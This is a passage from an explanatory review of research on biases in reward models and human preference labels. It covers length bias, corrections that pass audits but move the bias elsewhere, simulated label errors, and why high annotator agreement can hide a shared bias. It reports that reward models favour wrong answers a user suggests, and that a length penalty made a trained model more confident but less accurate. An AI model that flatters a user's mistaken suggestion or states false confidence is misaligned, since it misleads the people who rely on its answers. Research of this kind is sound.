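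Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' and people's rates of choosing the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points. New data can therefore reduce the bias, but the result does not show how much of the bias came from the original data.

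Using people as the reference also hides any bias they share with the models. For lists, the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs, the lowest rate of the five, so people must also have chosen the list in most pairs. If people overrate lists too, their agreement with the models is wrongly scored as correct.

### Tests with known answers

Questions with known answers avoid that problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words and a padded correct answer of about 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

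All five models had a length bias. An older model built on DeBERTa favoured the padded answers, while several newer ones penalized them. Developers had curated the newer models' training data to remove the usual preference for longer answers, and apparently overcorrected. The other tests found further biases.

| What changes | Effect on the reward models |
|---|---|
| The correct answer begins with an expression of doubt | Accuracy falls by 22.6% on average |
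| The correct answer moves to another position among the options | Results vary by 2% to 28% |
| The user suggests a wrong answer | Models prefer the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time |
| The response resembles a particular language model's style | Correlations with reward reach 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction |

The test with wrong suggestions used only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, so the errors were not due to an inability to answer the questions. Two of the newer models each agreed with correct suggestions at least 96% of the time, but one agreed with wrong suggestions 24% of the time and the other 58%.

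These biases follow identifiable features, so a single random flip rate describes them poorly. Most of them resemble the item biases from earlier sections, while position bias resembles a presentation bias. But the sign of the length bias depends on how developers prepared the training data, so a reward model's length bias does not measure how much its annotators overvalue length.

### A length correction that passes its audit

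Removing a measured bias is harder than it looks. *Reward Bias Substitution* re-examines a published correction that fits a smooth curve of reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. An auditor checking that correlation would conclude that the correction had worked.

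The researchers then tried best-of-N selection, which generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Selection depends only on how rewards differ between responses to the same prompt. After the correction, the four newer reward models favoured shorter responses within prompts, and for three of them the correlation between length and reward was stronger than before. On mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer responses, and the four newer ones did so more strongly than before the correction. For one model, the accuracy of the selected answers fell by 3.6 percentage points.

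For example, suppose a simple question has responses of 100 and 200 words, both with reward 1, and a request for an essay has responses of 500 and 600 words, both with reward 3. The reward model has no length bias within either prompt, but across all four responses, reward rises by about 0.47 for every 100 words. Subtracting that slope removes the overall correlation but creates a bias within each prompt. The shorter response now has an advantage of about 0.47, so best-of-N selection will favor it.

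Other corrections may do better. Fein and colleagues remove the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones. With 64 candidates per AlpacaEval prompt, this reduced the average absolute correlation within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04. It also improved a length-controlled measure of response quality in four of the five reward models. The same approach failed for agreement with the user, because it also reduced the models' agreement with users who were right.

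Suppressing one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports an experiment that added a length penalty to the reward used to train a language model with three billion parameters. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor factual accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. One likely reason is that expressions of doubt already lowered the reward and also take up words, so the length penalty added to the incentive to drop them.

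The paper also proves that no score computed on a fixed audit dataset can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. The proof constructs four cases that have identical audit data, including the true rewards, and differ only in the language model before training. Training with the corrected reward leads to a different outcome in each case. Telling these outcomes apart requires examining the responses of the trained models, including features that the correction did not target. None of the 30 published corrections that the researchers surveyed came with all of this evidence.

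### Adding random and systematic errors on purpose

In simulations, researchers know which labels are wrong, so they can compare kinds of error directly. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict a simulated person's 0-to-10 rating from the scores of ten language-model judges. With clean data, the model's R², the share of the variation in ratings that its predictions explain, was about 0.58.

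With random errors of about 3 points in 30% of the training data, R² stayed above 0.50. With systematic errors of up to 2 points in 50% of the data, it fell below 0.40. Because the shares differ, these results alone don't show that systematic errors do more harm. The paper plots both curves but gives no figures for the two kinds of error at the same share.

A rough calculation suggests how much the share of affected ratings could matter. Suppose every affected rating is 2 points too high, the true ratings have a standard deviation of 2, and the test data are clean. If a share f of the training ratings is affected, the predictions rise by 2f on average, which lowers R² by (2f)²/2² = f². R² would then fall to about 0.33 at a share of 50%, but only to 0.49 at 30%, which is close to the reported result for random errors.

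These are also ratings rather than comparisons. An annotator who rates everything 2 points too high still prefers the same response in every pair, so this systematic error would not affect pairwise data. Random errors of 3 points, however, would often reverse a close comparison.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, compared two kinds of label error, with the same share of labels corrupted in each case. They trained a reward model on comparisons with seven possible labels, from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (much better). Errors of the first kind, which they call systematic, moved a label one level up or down with equal probability. Errors of the second kind replaced it with any of the seven labels at random. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks with clean labels.

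| Share of labels affected | RewardBench, shifted | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, shifted | RM-Bench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 67.3% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 66.9% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 65.5% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 64.7% | 45.2% |

The systematic errors did almost no harm here, even when they affected every label. However, these errors are not much like a shared bias. They shift labels by one level in a random direction for each record, so most of the shifts average out. The shifts also do not depend on the content of the responses, and they can never reverse a preference, because moving +1 by one level gives either +2 or a tie.

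A bias towards length would behave differently because the changes it caused would not average out. If annotators always moved the label one level towards the longer response, a slight preference for the shorter response would become a tie, and a tie would become a win for the longer one. A shift of two levels would reverse slight preferences for the shorter response.

Afsharrad and colleagues attribute the robustness to the model's thresholds, which are the differences in reward at which one label changes to the next. Learned thresholds could correct for a habit of overstating the strength of every preference, but not for a bias towards length, because that correction would have to change direction depending on which response was longer. The reward function would learn the length bias instead.

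The random replacements are a case of Huber contamination in which the bad labels carry no information. A replaced label reverses the true preference with probability 3/7, so replacing half of the labels reverses about 21% of preferences. The results fit the theory of random flips quite well. Accuracy falls gradually while some signal remains and drops to around chance when none is left.

### R³M under three labelling rules

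Bukharin and colleagues tested R³M, the method that gives each surprising record its own shift, on three simulated robots. They generated labels from the true reward, fitted a reward model to them and trained each robot on that model. A score of 1 means the robot did as well as one trained on the true reward.

| Labelling rule | Robot | Standard method | R³M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic, τ = 3 | HalfCheetah | 0.79 | 0.89 |
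| Myopic, γ = 0.3 | HalfCheetah | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Myopic, γ = 0.5 | Ant | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Myopic, γ = 0.7 | Hopper | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Irrational, 6% of labels | HalfCheetah | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Irrational, 25% of labels | HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The stochastic rule picks one stretch of behaviour over another with probability σ(difference in reward/τ). This is the Bradley–Terry model with every score divided by τ. At τ = 1 the data are clean, and larger values only shrink the scores. With τ = 2, for example, the weights 4 : 2 : 1 become 2 : 1.4 : 1. The test therefore contains no corrupted records and measures how well each method handles weak preferences.

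The irrational rule reverses the pairs with the largest differences in reward, as an adaptive adversary with a limited budget might. Both methods performed very poorly when the rule reversed a quarter of the pairs, although randomly flipping pairs at a 25% rate would have left the better item more likely to win each comparison. R³M still scored higher than the standard method, but only 0.21.

The myopic rule is the most relevant to shared bias. It weights the last step of each stretch by 1, the step before it by γ, the one before that by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.3, a stretch with rewards 5, 0 and 0 scores 0.45, while one with 0, 0 and 2 scores 2. The simulated annotator prefers the second stretch, although its total reward is lower. The rule applies to every comparison, so all annotators share the bias and the corruption is not sparse. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their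 perturbations may not be sparse.

If each stretch had its own free score, a shared bias would make the true scores unidentifiable, so R³M's gains do not show that it can remove such a bias in general. The reward model in this experiment is more constrained, because it scores individual states and actions and adds up the results. The same state can appear early in one stretch, where the annotator almost ignores it, and late in another, where it counts fully. If good and bad states are equally likely to appear at either end, much of the bias averages out, as an order effect does when the order is random. That may be why the standard method also did fairly well on two of the robots. A bias towards long answers, like any item bias, would not average out.

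The size of the gain is also uncertain. With ten runs per method, the differences in the table are about 2.4 standard errors for HalfCheetah under the myopic rule, 1.7 for Hopper and 0.8 for Ant. The researchers chose each method's settings by the return the robot achieved, which requires knowing the true reward. R³M may have benefited more from this tuning because it has an extra setting, the penalty λ. The results suggest that R³M can help when a reward model is fit to labels from short-sighted annotators, but not that it identifies or corrects their bias.

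On real data, Bukharin and colleagues combined R³M with DPO and had Claude 3 Sonnet judge the responses. The combined method's win rate over the starting model was 64.1% for dialogue and 62.1% for summaries, compared with 59.9% and 57.7% for ordinary DPO. R³M gave nonzero shifts to 1.2% of the dialogue records and 10.8% of the summary records. These shares depend on λ, so they are not estimates of the contamination rate.

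### Labels that contradict the reference

Real human labels can disagree with a known reward more often than any ordinary flip model allows. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked two datasets in which people compared clips of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. The labels contradicted the simulator's reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in the other.

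If people judged by the simulator's reward and their answers flipped at a rate below one half, the expected disagreement would stay below 50%, even with Bradley–Terry upsets. The result is reliable only with enough labels, since the standard error would be 5 percentage points with 100 labels. If it holds, either most labels are wrong in a consistent way or people were judging by something other than the simulator's reward. Someone watching a short clip might prefer smooth movement, while the simulator rewards the pen's exact position.

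The researchers describe the disagreement as noise and think it limits their method's performance. When they added random errors to the labels in a separate test with simulated robots, performance dropped as the error rate approached 50%. Yet their method scored 70 and 89 on the two pen tasks with the human labels. If 60% of those labels were random reversals, they should have taught the robot to do the opposite of the task. The labels may contain useful information that the simulator's reward does not measure, or the robot may have learned mostly from the recorded behaviour in the dataset and relied little on the labels.

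A lower rate of disagreement can occur without any labeling errors. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, found that a reward model disagreed with 26% of the human labels in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, even after training on them. In the running example, genuine upsets alone would make the true scores disagree with 29% of the labels. Converting the 26% into a flip rate would require knowing how closely matched the responses were.

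### Why agreement cannot rule out a shared bias

Researchers often check labels by asking whether different annotators agree. If each independently prefers the first item with probability p, two annotators agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

This formula does not include the correct answer. With weights 4 : 2 : 1, average agreement over the three pairs is 60%. It stays at 60% when the eightfold length bias changes the apparent weights to 4 : 2 : 8, because the same three probabilities occur with different items. If C were 600 words longer instead of 300, its apparent weight would be 64 and average agreement would rise to 80%. A stronger shared bias can therefore make the labels look more reliable. Statistics that correct for chance agreement do not help, since annotators with the same bias agree more often than chance predicts.

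Low agreement is more informative than high agreement, because it shows that the labels are noisy, the items are close or the annotators have different standards. Training annotators with the same guidelines might raise agreement by removing careless mistakes, or by teaching everyone to overvalue the same feature.

Revel and colleagues compared their reward model with GPT-4 Turbo, which judged the same responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had matched the label both before and after training on the dialogue data, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had contradicted it both times. Because the two models were trained separately, their agreement may well point to mistakes in the human labels. But a different kind of judge helps only if it has different biases, and the agreement could also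 reflect a bias toward eloquent or positive language that both models share.

The same doubt applies to the experiments with R³M. Claude 3's choices differed more often from labels to which R³M had assigned a shift, which Bukharin and colleagues take as evidence that the method finds errors. But if a language model and a reward model both overvalue length, both will treat an honest preference for a short answer as a mistake. Distinguishing these explanations requires a reference unaffected by the shared bias, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a pair of responses that differ only in worthless padding.
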